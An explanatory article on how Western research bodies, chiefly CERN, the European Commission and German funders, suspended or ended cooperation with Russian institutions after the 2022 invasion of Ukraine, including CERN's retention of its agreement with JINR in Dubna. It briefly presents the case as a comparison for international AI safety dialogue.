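# Western scientific institutions' break with Russian institutions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

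## What ties linked Western and Russian science, and what does it mean to cut them?

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within two weeks, the European Commission, the main German research organisations and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had suspended some or all of their cooperation with Russian institutions, and many universities did the same. Most said they would keep working with individual Russian scientists. CERN let its agreement with Russia lapse at the end of November 2024, ending a partnership that dated from the 1960s.

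Research bodies had to decide quickly whether to cut ties. On the day of the invasion, as Science|Business (2022) reported, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called on the world to "fully isolate Russia by all means, in all formats". Germany's Foreign Office was already recommending a freeze on academic relations, and the German Rectors' Conference (HRK), which represents the country's universities, had called off a meeting with Russian institutions about joint master's degrees. Kurt Deketelaere, secretary general of the League of European Research Universities, could not see why anyone would punish innocent universities for their government's actions. He pointed out that European universities had not broken with China over Hong Kong. A CERN spokesman described scientific collaboration as a driver for peace, but twelve days later CERN's governing Council suspended Russia's observer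 status.

The 2022 break is a useful case for people who arrange AI safety engagement with a rival state, because they may one day have to decide what conduct by a government makes work with its institutions unacceptable. Such engagement means talks, joint statements or joint research with another country's experts or institutions, aimed at reducing dangers from advanced AI. Some of it is Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks on policy or security between experts from different countries who cannot bind their governments. Universities and institutes may have to make the decision to stop such talks, as they did with Russian ties in 2022. Few writers on the Russian break draw this comparison, so it is an inference and needs arguing for.

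### The ties before 2022

The oldest of the large ties was in particle physics. CERN's official summary of the relationship, *Russian Federation*, dates individual contacts with Soviet scientists to 1964, but Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto's *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* uses archival records to trace them to 1960. In July of that year, three physicists from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow, came to CERN for six months. Eleven socialist states had set up JINR as an international organisation in 1956. Two CERN researchers later went to Dubna.

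CERN and the Soviet atomic energy committee formalised their relationship on 4 July 1967 with an agreement on a new accelerator at Protvino, in the Moscow region. That October the accelerator reached 76 GeV, well over twice the energy of CERN's own machine. Each side had something the other wanted. *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (CERN Courier, 2003) recounts that the joint programme included equipment for extracting the beam and separating its particles, and that mixed teams then ran experiments at energies CERN could not reach with its own machine. One team found that positive kaons become more likely to interact with protons as the energy rises, and later measurements at CERN and in the United States showed the same pattern for other particles.

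Getting the equipment to Protvino took some ingenuity because Western export controls restricted sales to the Eastern bloc. Swiss officials interpreted the rules generously and other European governments gave permission, but the United States blocked a laser, so the Soviet side had to find a substitute. CERN packed a large shipment in June 1968. The collaboration continued after Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August.

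An invasion had not always led to a break, so people who opposed the 2022 measures had a precedent. The precedent is imperfect because Czechoslovakia did not belong to CERN in 1968, whereas Ukraine had been an associate member since 2016. Cold War exchange also had less innocent purposes than the phrase "science as a bridge" suggests. Hof and colleagues describe governments using it to show off their superiority and sometimes to spy. CERN staff questioned the exchange in the 1970s, after the Soviet authorities imprisoned the physicist Yuri Orlov.

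Russia inherited the Soviet position and for a while expected to improve on it. It gained observer status at CERN in 1991, and two years later the two sides signed a three-year agreement whose ultimate goal, according to CERN (1993), was full Russian membership. Russia never became a full member, but it contributed to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator, under a 1996 protocol and later additions, and its institutes joined the experiments there. The last contract between the two, an International Cooperation Agreement (ICA), took effect on 1 December 2019. An ICA is a treaty-like agreement that lets institutes from a non-member country take part in CERN's work, normally for five years at a time with automatic renewal. According to *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (Physics Today, 2024), about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before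 the invasion, several hundred of them from JINR.

In Germany, the ties ran mostly through universities and funders. HRK's *Consequences for German-Russian Higher Education Cooperation* reports 970 partnerships between 214 German universities and 279 Russian institutions. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's largest research funder, kept an office in Moscow from 2003. In the three years before the invasion, it supported more than 300 German-Russian projects worth over €110 million in total, according to DFG's *Support for refugee researchers / Joint funding projects with Russia suspended*.

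The European Union had a science and technology agreement with Russia from 2000. Russian researchers took part in 138 projects under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, and received about €14 million from it, according to Science|Business. That is less than 0.02% of the programme's nearly €80 billion, but it understates the cooperation. The EU Delegation to Russia's *Compendium of Science & Technology Cooperation* (2021) explains that the EU no longer funded Russian participants automatically, and that the Russian science ministry ran its own calls to pay for them. A separate scheme, ERA.Net RUS Plus, pooled money from 22 funders and programme managers on the European side and eight in Russia. Its first call supported 63 projects with about €20 million, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The compendium describes the relationship as a great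 success and says Russian institutes were expected to be active in the next programme too. This praise is promotional, since EU diplomats wrote the compendium with the Russian ministry's help to attract applicants, but it shows that both sides were still advertising more cooperation in 2021.

### The kinds of tie

These ties differ in who signs them, which largely settles who can end them. From the most formal to the least:

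1. Membership or observer status gives a state a place in the body that governs an organisation. CERN now has 25 member states, by the count in tv3.lt's *Sinkevičius ir ministrai su CERN vadovu aptarė Lietuvos siekį* (2026). Russia, as an observer, could attend Council sessions.
2. An intergovernmental agreement commits ministries. The German and Russian research ministers signed a ten-year "road map" for joint work in December 2018, as described in BIBB's *GOVET to support the BMBF in the implementation of vocational education*.
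3. An institute-level memorandum commits only the institutes that sign it, as when a German and a Russian university agree to exchange students.
4. Joint funding pays for a project from both sides. Under a scheme that the DFG ran with the Russian Science Foundation, teams from the two countries applied together for three years of work in any field.
5. Joint events need no lasting commitment. CERN and JINR held a summer school for physics students.
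6. Co-authorship can do without any agreement between institutions. A German and a Russian chemist who write a paper together have such a tie, and the journal prints each one's institute under the title.
7. Individual employment is a contract between one person and one employer. Sasha Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who attended that summer school as a student, works at DESY, the German accelerator laboratory in Hamburg.

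The most formal ties can be the hardest to cut. Russia is a full member of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor being built in southern France. On the day of the invasion, an ITER spokesman noted that the agreement has no provision for removing a member. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia was still taking part in September 2026, despite EU sanctions.

Cutting a formal tie can also end less formal ones that depend on it. A physicist employed in Novosibirsk could work at CERN because agreements covered Russian institutes. Once those agreements ended, the physicist could stay only by finding an employer elsewhere. Glazov's job did not depend on such an agreement. A boycott can also leave some ties in place. The academic boycott by six Dutch universities does not cover a Dutch institute in St Petersburg. Together they still pay more than €300,000 a year for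 it, partly to keep in touch with individual Russian scholars (Linthorst, 2026, *Zes Nederlandse universiteiten betalen nog steeds tonnen voor instituut in Rusland*). "Cutting ties with Russia" can therefore describe quite different policies.

### Suspension and termination

A suspension halts cooperation but leaves the agreement in force, so whoever imposed the suspension can lift it. A termination ends the agreement, either by notice or by letting it expire, and resuming cooperation then requires negotiating a new one.

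CERN first suspended one tie with Russia and then let another expire. Its Council suspended Russia's observer status "until further notice" (*Two Hundred and Sixth Session of the Council*, 2022) but left the International Cooperation Agreement (ICA) in force. Letting the ICA expire required a decision, because it would have renewed automatically for another five years unless one side gave written notice at least six months beforehand (*Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement*, 2022).

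Even a suspension can severely restrict joint work. DFG's *Information Regarding German-Russian Proposals and Cooperation Projects* (2022) stopped the exchange of data, samples and equipment and ruled out trips to Russia and joint workshops. German teams kept their own share of the funding, and visiting researchers could finish stays already under way. A suspension can also be open-ended. On the page about its former Moscow office, the DFG describes institutional cooperation with Russia as "currently" suspended and gives no end date.

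The wording of an announcement is a poor guide to whether cooperation has been suspended or terminated. The HRK wrote that German universities were "suspending" cooperation until further notice, but listed the "termination" of joint research projects among the measures. It is safer to check whether an agreement remains that someone could reactivate.

### Voluntary decisions and legal sanctions

A research body that voluntarily stops cooperating can decide to start again. A sanctions listing, by contrast, is a government's legal designation of a named institution, which can freeze the institution's assets or restrict trade with it. People under that government's jurisdiction must comply with the listing whatever their university's position, and only the government can lift it.

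CERN's member states chose to break with Russia. In March 2022, the CERN Council noted that the management would comply with all applicable international sanctions, and it separately made its own decisions about observer status and new collaborations. Hof and colleagues write that CERN excluded Russia in accordance with UN sanctions, but the Council cited a UN General Assembly resolution that deplored the invasion and imposed no sanctions.

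Government pressure without legal force lies somewhere in between. Science|Business reported that Berlin had "instructed" German universities to freeze relations, but it quoted the HRK's president as saying that the Foreign Office had "recommended" it. BMBF's *Successful projects with the Russian Federation and Belarus* (2022) states that the research ministry froze its own activities with Russia. In *Solidarity with partners in Ukraine* (2022), the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany, which brings together the country's main research organisations, recommended a freeze but left the decisions to each member. A university could formally have refused, but it may not have felt free to refuse a government that pays for much of its research.

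The European Commission's first step applied to its own programmes. On 2 March 2022, its research commissioner announced that it would enter no further cooperation projects with Russian entities, Killeen reports in *Europe Cuts Ties With Russian Researchers, EU Suspends Funding*. This did not forbid universities from working with Russian colleagues with other funding.

### Affiliation and nationality

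An affiliation rule restricts people according to where they work, whereas a nationality rule restricts them according to their citizenship. Under an affiliation rule, a Russian citizen employed by a French university is unaffected, but an Italian employed by an institute in Moscow is excluded. CERN adopted an affiliation rule when it ended its agreements, announcing that it would continue relations with scientists of Russian nationality "otherwise affiliated" (CERN, 2023). The DFG's restrictions likewise applied to researchers employed at Russian institutions.

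The distinction matters morally because people have more control over where they work than where they were born. It is less clear in practice, because most people who work at Russian institutes are presumably Russian and can leave only if they find a job abroad.

Rules aimed at institutions also affect individuals. In October 2026, two Ukrainian ministries asked the world's research bodies to halt institutional cooperation with Russian institutes, regardless of any researcher's citizenship, nationality or ethnic origin, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Україна закликає міжнародну наукову спільноту припинити співпрацю з науковими установами РФ*. The same letter urged journals to reject manuscripts without review if the authors had ties to such institutes, so a physicist in Moscow could have a paper returned unread because of an affiliation. The ministries wrote after a Russian drone struck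 the headquarters of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences in Kyiv, killing two people and wounding seven, according to LB.ua's *Міністерство освіти закликало міжнародну наукову спільноту відмовитись від співпраці з росіянами* (2026).

### Main dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | Russia begins its full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Physics Today |
| 25 February 2022 | German research organisations recommend a freeze | Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany |
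| 2 March 2022 | European Commission rules out further projects with Russian entities | Killeen |
| 8 March 2022 | CERN suspends Russia's observer status | CERN |
| 16 June 2022 | CERN declares its intention to end the ICA with Russia | CERN |
| December 2023 | CERN decides to end its ICAs with Russia and Belarus | CERN |
| 27 June 2024 | CERN's cooperation with Belarus ends | CERN |
| 30 November 2024 | CERN's cooperation with Russian institutions ends | CERN |
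| 28 September 2026 | Russian drone hits Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences | LB.ua |
| October 2026 | Ukrainian ministries call for a halt to institutional cooperation | Interfax-Ukraine |

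## How did CERN end its agreements with Russia and Belarus?

CERN's agreement with Russia expired two years and nine months after the invasion, partly because it ran in five-year terms and partly because the Council chose not to exclude Russian institutes sooner.

### The measures of March 2022

The CERN Council met in an extraordinary closed session on 8 March 2022. In a resolution (CERN, 2022), it condemned the invasion as a violation of the UN Charter, suspended Russia's observer status and decided that CERN would enter no new collaborations with Russia or its institutions. It also promised to support Ukrainian physicists. Russia lost its seat at Council sessions, but existing collaborations continued because they did not require observer status.

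The resolution required a two-thirds majority of all member states. CERN had 23 at the time, so at least 16 had to vote in favour, and an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

On 25 March the Council went further, this time needing only a simple majority of the states voting. It suspended or cancelled joint events, and it suspended the participation of CERN scientists in the scientific committees of Russian and Belarusian institutes and of those institutes' scientists in CERN's committees. Most consequentially, it stopped giving contracts of association, which allow visiting scientists to work at CERN, to anyone new from an institute in Russia or Belarus, according to the French text of the resolution from CERN (2022). Scientists who already had these contracts kept them.

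The Council also welcomed what it called the de facto suspension by CERN's management of all exchanges of money, materials and staff with the two countries. The suspension cannot have been complete. A year later, *CERN Status and News* (Mnich, 2023), a slide presentation by CERN's research director, reported that physicists from Russian institutes were still helping to operate the experiments. CERN still expected Russia to pay its share of the running costs, and transferring the money was "complicated but at the moment still possible".

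### June 2022: a declaration of intent

In March the Council had also announced that it would consider in June whether to suspend the cooperation agreements. This was a much bigger step because those agreements, together with a separate memorandum for each experiment, gave the institutes their right to take part. Suspending them could have stopped the work almost at once. The Council asked the management for an action plan well before the June session, as CERN's *Two Hundred and Seventh Session of the Council* (2022) records, and the Council's president met many of the national delegates to prepare for it.

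On 16 June 2022, after what CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Eighth Session of the Council* (2022) describes as "extensive discussion and a series of votes", the CERN Council declared that it intended to terminate the agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024. It kept the March restrictions in force and reserved the right to decide otherwise if the situation in Ukraine changed. CERN's director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, spoke of "leaving the door ajar" for later collaboration, according to Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*. At the same session, the member states waived the second instalment of Ukraine's 2022 contribution and agreed to cover the shortfall themselves.

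In June 2022, the CERN Council announced that it intended to terminate the agreements. It could still abandon that plan, and Russian institutes went on working at CERN for more than two years. Some press accounts overstate what happened by dating the break itself to June 2022. *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024), an AFP report in The Moscow Times, says the Council agreed then to terminate the agreements, and Meduza's *Concerning CERN* describes a shift from a freeze to a complete halt.

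The Council did not explain in its resolutions why it preferred expiry to suspension. The LHC's schedule may have been a factor. CERN was restarting the collider after a long shutdown, and in March it had planned to have beams ready for physics on 15 June, the day before the Council met. Physicists from Russian institutes helped to run the detectors, so it would have been a bad time to send them home. This explanation is inferred from the dates, and the Council has not confirmed it.

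### The notice clause and the vote of December 2023

The agreement with Russia would renew automatically unless one side gave six months' written notice. CERN cites the same rule from Article 10 of its 1994 agreement with Belarus.

To end the Belarusian agreement when its term expired on 27 June 2024, CERN had to give notice by late December 2023. The Russian term ran until 30 November 2024, so notice was due by about the end of May. National delegations discussed the agreements at an informal meeting on 29 August 2023, according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Thirteenth Session of the Council* (2023). The Council took both decisions on 15 December 2023, although it could have waited until the spring to decide on Russia. The Belarusian deadline was less than two weeks away, and missing it would have renewed that agreement until 2029.

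CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023) records that the Council also ended the protocols and addenda to the two main agreements, along with every other agreement and experiment memorandum that let the two countries' national institutes take part in CERN's programme. One of these memoranda covered the worldwide computing grid that processes LHC data, so CERN announced that Russian computing centres would leave the grid on the same date. According to Meduza, CERN wrote to the Russian participants three days after the vote to say that any contract running past 30 November 2024 would end automatically on that day.

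CERN does not publish how its member states vote. The Geneva Observer reported that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained on ending the cooperation with Russia, according to an article by the Russian-language science outlet T-invariant that Meduza republished. If this second-hand account is right, at most 17 of the 23 member states voted in favour. The June 2022 resolutions needed two thirds of all members, or 16 votes. If the same threshold applied in December, the decision passed with at most one vote to spare.

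Both agreements expired on schedule. The five-year agreement with Russia ran through 30 November. The Russian Foreign Ministry dates its end to 1 December, the first day after it expired, according to TASS's *Russia-CERN cooperation agreement terminated on December 1* (2024). Mnich (2024) had explained that April, in *CERN Status and News*, that from then on nobody at a Russian institute could be a registered user of CERN or visit the site. The main exception was for selected students and their advisers, who could keep a computer account for a year, with extensions case by case, so that the students could finish their theses remotely.

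The agreement with JINR, the institute in Dubna, was a separate contract, and the Council decided not to terminate it.

Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's Foreign Ministry, called CERN's decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). The Institute of Nuclear Physics in Siberia was more measured, predicting that research would suffer both at CERN and in Russia. But Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a state nuclear research centre in Moscow, welcomed the specialists' return, calling it "basically a gift for us" in March 2024.

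### What the delay allowed

CERN and the experiments used the time to replace Russian work. Each group that builds and maintains a detector knows its own part of it, so others have to learn a group's job before it leaves. Stéphane Willocq, the incoming spokesperson of ATLAS, one of the two largest LHC experiments, told Physics Today that his colleagues were moving tasks and know-how to other institutes in the collaboration. The Siberian institute expected to finish handing over its work to colleagues from CERN's member states by November 2024, with six of its researchers staying until the agreement ended.

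CERN began replacing Russian contributions well before the final vote. By April 2023, according to Mnich, it had taken over all of Russia's promised contributions to the upgrade of the accelerator itself. The committee that reviews the LHC experiments had also urged them to depend as little as possible on Russian equipment that they needed by a particular date. The experiments were slower to adjust their budgets. They still counted on Russian and Belarusian money for 2024, and left it out only in their requests for 2025.

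Mnich told Physics Today that he thought the handover had worked "in most cases", though there might be "exceptions where science will suffer". He was not an independent judge, since he was assessing his own management's work, but he had no obvious reason to volunteer the exceptions.

The delay also gave individuals time to look for a job outside Russia, and about 90 found one that let them stay at CERN. An immediate suspension in June 2022 would have given them almost no time. But the delay also meant that CERN kept working with institutes in Russia for more than two years after condemning some of them for supporting the invasion.

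### Stated reasons and reported pressures

The Council's main reason throughout was that Russia had attacked Ukraine with the involvement of Belarus, and that aggression by one country against another went against the values of an organisation founded after the Second World War to bring nations together through peaceful science. It also noted that Ukraine was an associate member. CERN (2022) said the Council took the measures of 25 March to express solidarity with the Ukrainian people; the Council did not claim that they would shorten the war.

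On 25 March the Council also strongly condemned statements by some of the institutes backing the invasion. It did not accuse any of them of military research, although each resolution on Russia quotes or paraphrases the article of CERN's founding convention that bars the laboratory from military work.

The argument inside CERN seems to have been blunter. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, told Physics Today that the debate centered on whether CERN should keep working with institutes, including JINR, that in her view backed the war and did military and dual-use research, meaning research with both civilian and military applications. Hryn'ova took part in the dispute and criticized the cooperation, so her account may give this concern more weight than the delegates did. But many governments had to agree on the wording of the published resolutions, which may well leave out some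 of their reasons for voting in favor.

Meduza reports that scientists and politicians on both sides lobbied in public and behind the scenes, but it places this lobbying in 2024, when the open question was JINR. The Council had already voted in December 2023 to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus, so the 2024 lobbying cannot explain that vote.

The article also assigns Kovalchuk a large part in the break, largely on the word of an unnamed ATLAS group leader who says Kovalchuk spent years urging Putin towards isolation. The remarks it quotes from Kovalchuk all date from after the December vote, so they are good evidence that an influential Russian official welcomed the outcome but much weaker evidence that he helped bring it about. The Council had also declared its intention to end the agreements a year and a half before the vote.

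### How many scientists the break affected

The published head counts range from about 1,000 down to 15. They mostly disagree because they count different people on different dates.

| Date | Figure | Who it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | About 1,000 | Scientists from institutes in Russia who worked at CERN, including several hundred from JINR | Physics Today |
| June 2024 | Around 15 | Belarusian scientists who lost their cooperation with CERN | The Moscow Times |
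| September 2024 | Fewer than 500 | Scientists still at Russian institutes, a group that CERN distinguished from JINR staff | The Moscow Times |
| Late November 2024 | Fewer than 350 | Scientists still at a Russian institute just before the agreement expired | The Swiss Times |

The last figure comes from a news agency report in The Swiss Times, *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024). An Associated Press report in The Independent gives another starting figure for March 2022, when nearly 7% of about 18,000 CERN researchers, or roughly 1,250 people, had links to Russian institutions. The report does not define "links", which may be a looser category than working at CERN.

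The figure of 1,000 includes JINR's scientists, who were not subject to the decision to end the agreement with Russia, so subtracting 350 from it does not give the number of people who left. Excluding several hundred JINR scientists leaves perhaps 600 to 800 people at Russia's national institutes before the war, depending on what "several hundred" means. That number fell to fewer than 350.

The roughly 90 people who found posts elsewhere account for some of the decline. Others presumably finished their projects or went home. Nobody could replace them, because CERN had given no new association contracts to people from Russian institutes since March 2022. The drop between September and November 2024 is harder to measure, because "fewer than 500" and "fewer than 350" are both upper limits.

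These numbers are also a poor guide to how many people had to leave Geneva. Most physicists on LHC experiments work from their home institutes, and CERN told Chemistry World that most of its remaining users from Russian institutes did not live in the region. The break meant these users lost access to data and to their collaboration. Those who lived near CERN also risked losing their visas.

### What it cost CERN

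Russia had paid about 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards maintaining and running the LHC experiments. The Moscow Times puts this at around 4.5% of their annual operating costs. Russia was an observer, not a member state, so the money did not go into CERN's general budget, which was 1.3 billion francs in 2023. The loss caused the experiments minor difficulty but hardly affected CERN as a whole.

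The equipment Russia had promised for a major upgrade of the LHC and its detectors mattered more. Physics Today, citing Mnich, values these in-kind contributions at 50 million francs, spread over several years. The Moscow Times gives 40 million for the LHC upgrade, and neither explains the difference. Mnich's slides of April 2023 give about 20 million, but that figure covers only the upgrades of the ATLAS and CMS detectors and includes Belarus and JINR. The 50 million is the best figure for the whole Russian commitment because it expressly covers both the accelerator and the experiments.

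CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, told AFP that other member states would take over the yearly payments and that CERN would fill the gap in the upgrade, with no delay expected. Even 50 million francs is less than 4% of CERN's annual budget. But money alone could not replace everything Russia contributed. Mnich had warned the experiments in 2023 that they might not be able to divide Russia's work evenly among the remaining partners, because some of it needed special expertise and facilities.

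### The position in 2026

CERN has not publicly moved to resume cooperation with Russia or Belarus. Its summary of the Council meeting on 25 and 26 June 2026, *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), lists no item on either country.

Russia formally kept its observer status after the agreements ended, though the status was suspended. In April 2024 Mnich still listed Russia as a suspended observer. The Council could restore Russia's seat, but that alone would not let any Russian institute back into an experiment.

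## Why did CERN keep its agreement with the institute in Dubna?

CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna because a vote to end it fell short of a two-thirds majority. In June 2024, six months after the CERN Council voted to end its agreements with Russia and Belarus, 13 of the 23 member states reportedly voted to end this one too. They needed 16, so the agreement renewed automatically.

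### A Russian institute or an international one?

JINR's legal structure resembles CERN's. It has fifteen member states, including Armenia, Egypt, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, and each government has one representative on its governing committee. Its charter allows its research to be used only for peaceful purposes. According to JINR (2026), the committee met that March to approve the institute's vice-directors and set up a working group on revising the charter.

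In practice, Russia dominates the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR). *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) puts Russia's share of JINR's 2023 budget of nearly $200 million at over 80%, and reports that 93% of its roughly 5,000 staff are Russian citizens. The staffing figure comes from a local website, but it is consistent with Qazinform's report, in *Kazakhstan strengthens cooperation with Joint Institute for Nuclear Research*, that Kazakhstan's 84 specialists are the second-largest national group. If 93% of the staff are Russian, all the other nationalities together come to about 350 people.

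JINR also depends on Moscow more than it once did. The Soviet Union contributed about 47% of the budget (Hryn'ova 2024, *Potemkin village of Russian science*). Only one director in seventy years, the Hungarian physicist Dezső Kiss (1989–1991), has come from another country.

JINR members Poland, Czechia and Ukraine stopped taking part in 2022, and Slovakia suspended its participation in 2023. The position of Bulgaria and Romania is unclear. Hryn'ova counted both as suspended in 2024 but as active members in 2026, and JINR's research plan for 2026 warns that their governments may limit cooperation.

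CERN's member states knew all this when they voted. In a June 2022 resolution, the CERN Council recorded that JINR was an intergovernmental organisation but had close ties to the Russian government, which provided most of its funding.

### What the 2022 restrictions left in place

In a separate resolution on 25 March 2022, the Council placed JINR under the same limits on joint events and scientific committees as Russian institutes, and ruled out new collaborations with it. JINR also lost its observer status at the Council, which it had gained in September 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea. CERN stopped using its own observer rights in Dubna.

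These measures still applied in June 2026, according to CERN's help page for visiting scientists, *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. But JINR's existing teams remain in the LHC experiments, and JINR still belongs to the worldwide computing grid that Russia's national computing centres had to leave.

It is less clear whether JINR can send new people. The Council banned new contracts of association for Russian and Belarusian institutes, but its summary of the JINR measures does not include that ban. In June 2024, T-invariant's *Window to the West* reported that scientists from Russia and Belarus were going to JINR specifically to get new passes for CERN. Six months later, in the article that Meduza republished, T-invariant reported that only people affiliated with JINR before the invasion could work at the collider. CERN may have tightened its practice in between, or one of the reports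 may be wrong.

### The vote of June 2024

The Council began treating JINR differently from Russia well before the vote. In June 2022, on the day it announced its intention to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus, it said only that it would "review" its participation in the JINR agreement in good time before the notice deadline. That agreement dated from 2010, ran until January 2025 and had the same renewal clause as the Russian one.

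The review led to at least two votes. The first, in March 2024, also failed to reach two thirds, and T-invariant reported that Germany's abstention was decisive. That is doubtful if the count was the same as in June, because one more vote would have brought the total to only 14.

Both sides campaigned before the second vote. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the CERN Council, told The Times on 5 June that the agreement gave Russian spies a back door to advanced research. He had represented Ukraine at the institute for most of the period from 1997 to 2022. On 13 June, Vladimir Putin ceremonially started up a new collider in Dubna and declared Russia open to scientific cooperation. A physicist at the institute told T-invariant that the start-up was a routine test turned into a publicity event.

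Putin's visit may have hurt JINR's case. According to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, also attended, and Putin said that joint work by science and industry was crucial to national security. Hryn'ova emailed quotations from the meeting to a CERN mailing list, arguing that they showed JINR was working in the interests of Russia's military industry.

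The official record, CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024), gives the outcome in one sentence, without a vote count. The figure of 13 votes comes from T-invariant. Swissinfo confirms that the motion missed the two-thirds majority, that many countries abstained and that only Hungary clearly opposed it. If both accounts are right, up to nine countries abstained or did not vote, and the threshold must have been two thirds of all member states, because 13 votes to one would have passed if only votes cast had counted.

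The decision in December 2023 to end the agreement with Russia had probably passed with 16 or 17 votes. On these second-hand figures, ending the JINR agreement had three or four fewer votes in favour, which was enough of a difference to keep it in place.

Little is known about why those governments held back. Hungary's delegate, László Lengyel, told Swissinfo that his position was not political and that he wanted to continue a collaboration that worked well. The countries that abstained have not published their reasons. Andrei Rostovtsev, a physicist who wanted to keep the agreement, told T-invariant that delegates would vote as their governments recommended, so opinion among CERN's scientists may have mattered little.

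Because nobody gave notice, the agreement now runs until January 2030. To stop it renewing again, CERN would have to give notice by late July 2029. CERN might be able to act sooner, since its Council considered suspending the agreement in 2022.

### Hryn'ova's evidence on Dubna

Hryn'ova, the Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, works for the French research centre CNRS and campaigns for other countries to impose sanctions on JINR. She began her research after reading in December 2022 that a factory in Dubna made Kh-101 cruise missiles, according to Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts* (2026).

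Her 2026 paper relies on public documents. The most important are JINR's annual research plans, which name its projects and partners. She also uses JINR's annual reports and brochures, local companies' websites and a 2022 history of the city co-written by its first post-Soviet mayor. To find out which partners are sanctioned, she checks OpenSanctions, a database that gathers governments' sanctions lists.

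The missile design bureau Raduga and the factory that builds its missiles are across the Volga from JINR, and a plant next to the factory makes military drones. Missiles from Dubna include the Kh-22 that hit an apartment block in Dnipro in January 2023, killing at least 46 people, and the Kh-101 that hit a children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. The links Hryn'ova describes between JINR and this industry are mainly training and joint projects.

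**Training.** JINR's management initiated the founding of Dubna State University in 1994, and JINR scientists teach there. Figures that the university's rector presented in 2009 show where its graduates found work:

| Employer in Dubna | Share of graduates |
|---|---|
| JINR | 30% |
| Raduga, missile design | 10% |
| Tensor, nuclear plant instruments and security systems | 10% |
| Atoll, underwater monitoring | 6% |
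| The missile factory, a radiation-equipment firm and an acoustics institute, together | 13% |

Hryn'ova concludes that over 30% of graduates joined military-industrial companies. This share includes Tensor, which supplies the defence ministry but also makes equipment for civilian power plants. Raduga and the missile factory together took between 10% and 23%, depending on how the last group divides. These figures predate the full-scale invasion by 13 years, but she also cites a university programme launched in 2023 to train 30 engineers a year for the drone plant. From 1999 to 2015, JINR scientists taught an electronics course at another university's Dubna campus, whose purpose was to train specialists for JINR and Raduga.

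The most direct link between JINR and Raduga appears in a 2014 JINR report, which describes tests of electronic modules for a physics experiment, partly with a particle beam at CERN and partly on Raduga's test stands, under the supervision of a military representative. The missile factory is also listed as a participant in a JINR computing project in the plan for 2012, and Raduga in the plan for 2016.

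More recent projects mostly involve companies indirectly connected to the weapons makers. JINR is helping to develop a helicopter drone powered by hydrogen fuel cells. Its partner belongs to Sistema, a conglomerate that publicly gave up its military subsidiaries, including the owner of the drone plant, in 2022. Hryn'ova argues that the plant would be interested in the technology. This is plausible, but it does not show that the plant has received any. JINR is also developing a radiation-resistant detector with a company linked to the state arms conglomerate Rostec. Hryn'ova considers the detector suitable for both civilian and defence uses. JINR's filter membranes go into portable water purifiers marketed to soldiers, among others.

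She also counts at least 80 sanctioned institutions among JINR's 212 Russian partners. Ukraine has sanctioned 71 of them, the United States 35 and the European Union 20. Many are therefore under Ukrainian sanctions that other governments have not matched.

JINR owns a resort near Alushta in occupied Crimea, where it held an event for young scientists as recently as June 2025. Its event websites and proceedings regularly describe the resort as in Russia. Its research plan for 2026 lists a physics institute in occupied Donetsk, which Russian authorities set up under the name of a Ukrainian institute that had moved away. According to Hryn'ova (2026), in *There is nothing apolitical about the scientists behind Russian weapons*, the same plan includes a project with a marine biology institute in Sevastopol, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency had provided funding in 2016.

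### What such documents can prove

The evidence on occupied Ukraine is the strongest. JINR itself lists the partners, and its own event pages are enough to show that it treats occupied territory as Russian. But they do not show that it contributed militarily to the war.

The research plans are weaker evidence of active cooperation, as Hryn'ova's own earlier work shows. When she checked the plan for 2024, she found listed contacts who had died, retired or never heard of the project. She estimated that JINR's claim to work with 990 institutions was at least 10% too high, and probably closer to 25%. If JINR exaggerates its foreign partnerships, its plans may also list Russian partners with whom it does little. The plans also cannot rule out closer ties, because missile makers keep most of their work secret.

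These documents do not establish her largest claim, which is that JINR's long cooperation with Dubna's military companies made possible the recent rapid improvements in missile and bomb design. The sources she cites show that JINR made a real contribution by helping to train a workforce those companies draw on. But she does not trace any particular technology from CERN through JINR into a weapon, or show that Raduga would have lacked engineers without JINR.

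The evidence supports treating JINR as a security risk, but it doesn't show that CERN's cooperation has already improved Russian missiles. A ban on cooperation could still be reasonable without such proof, because by the time anyone could document a transfer of technology to a missile maker, it would be too late to prevent it.

### The replies

CERN has answered the accusations in general terms. Its spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, told Swissinfo in 2024 that JINR was internationally organised, much like CERN, and that all of CERN's collaborations were peaceful. He added that CERN had already severely restricted the relationship and that it was now symbolic.

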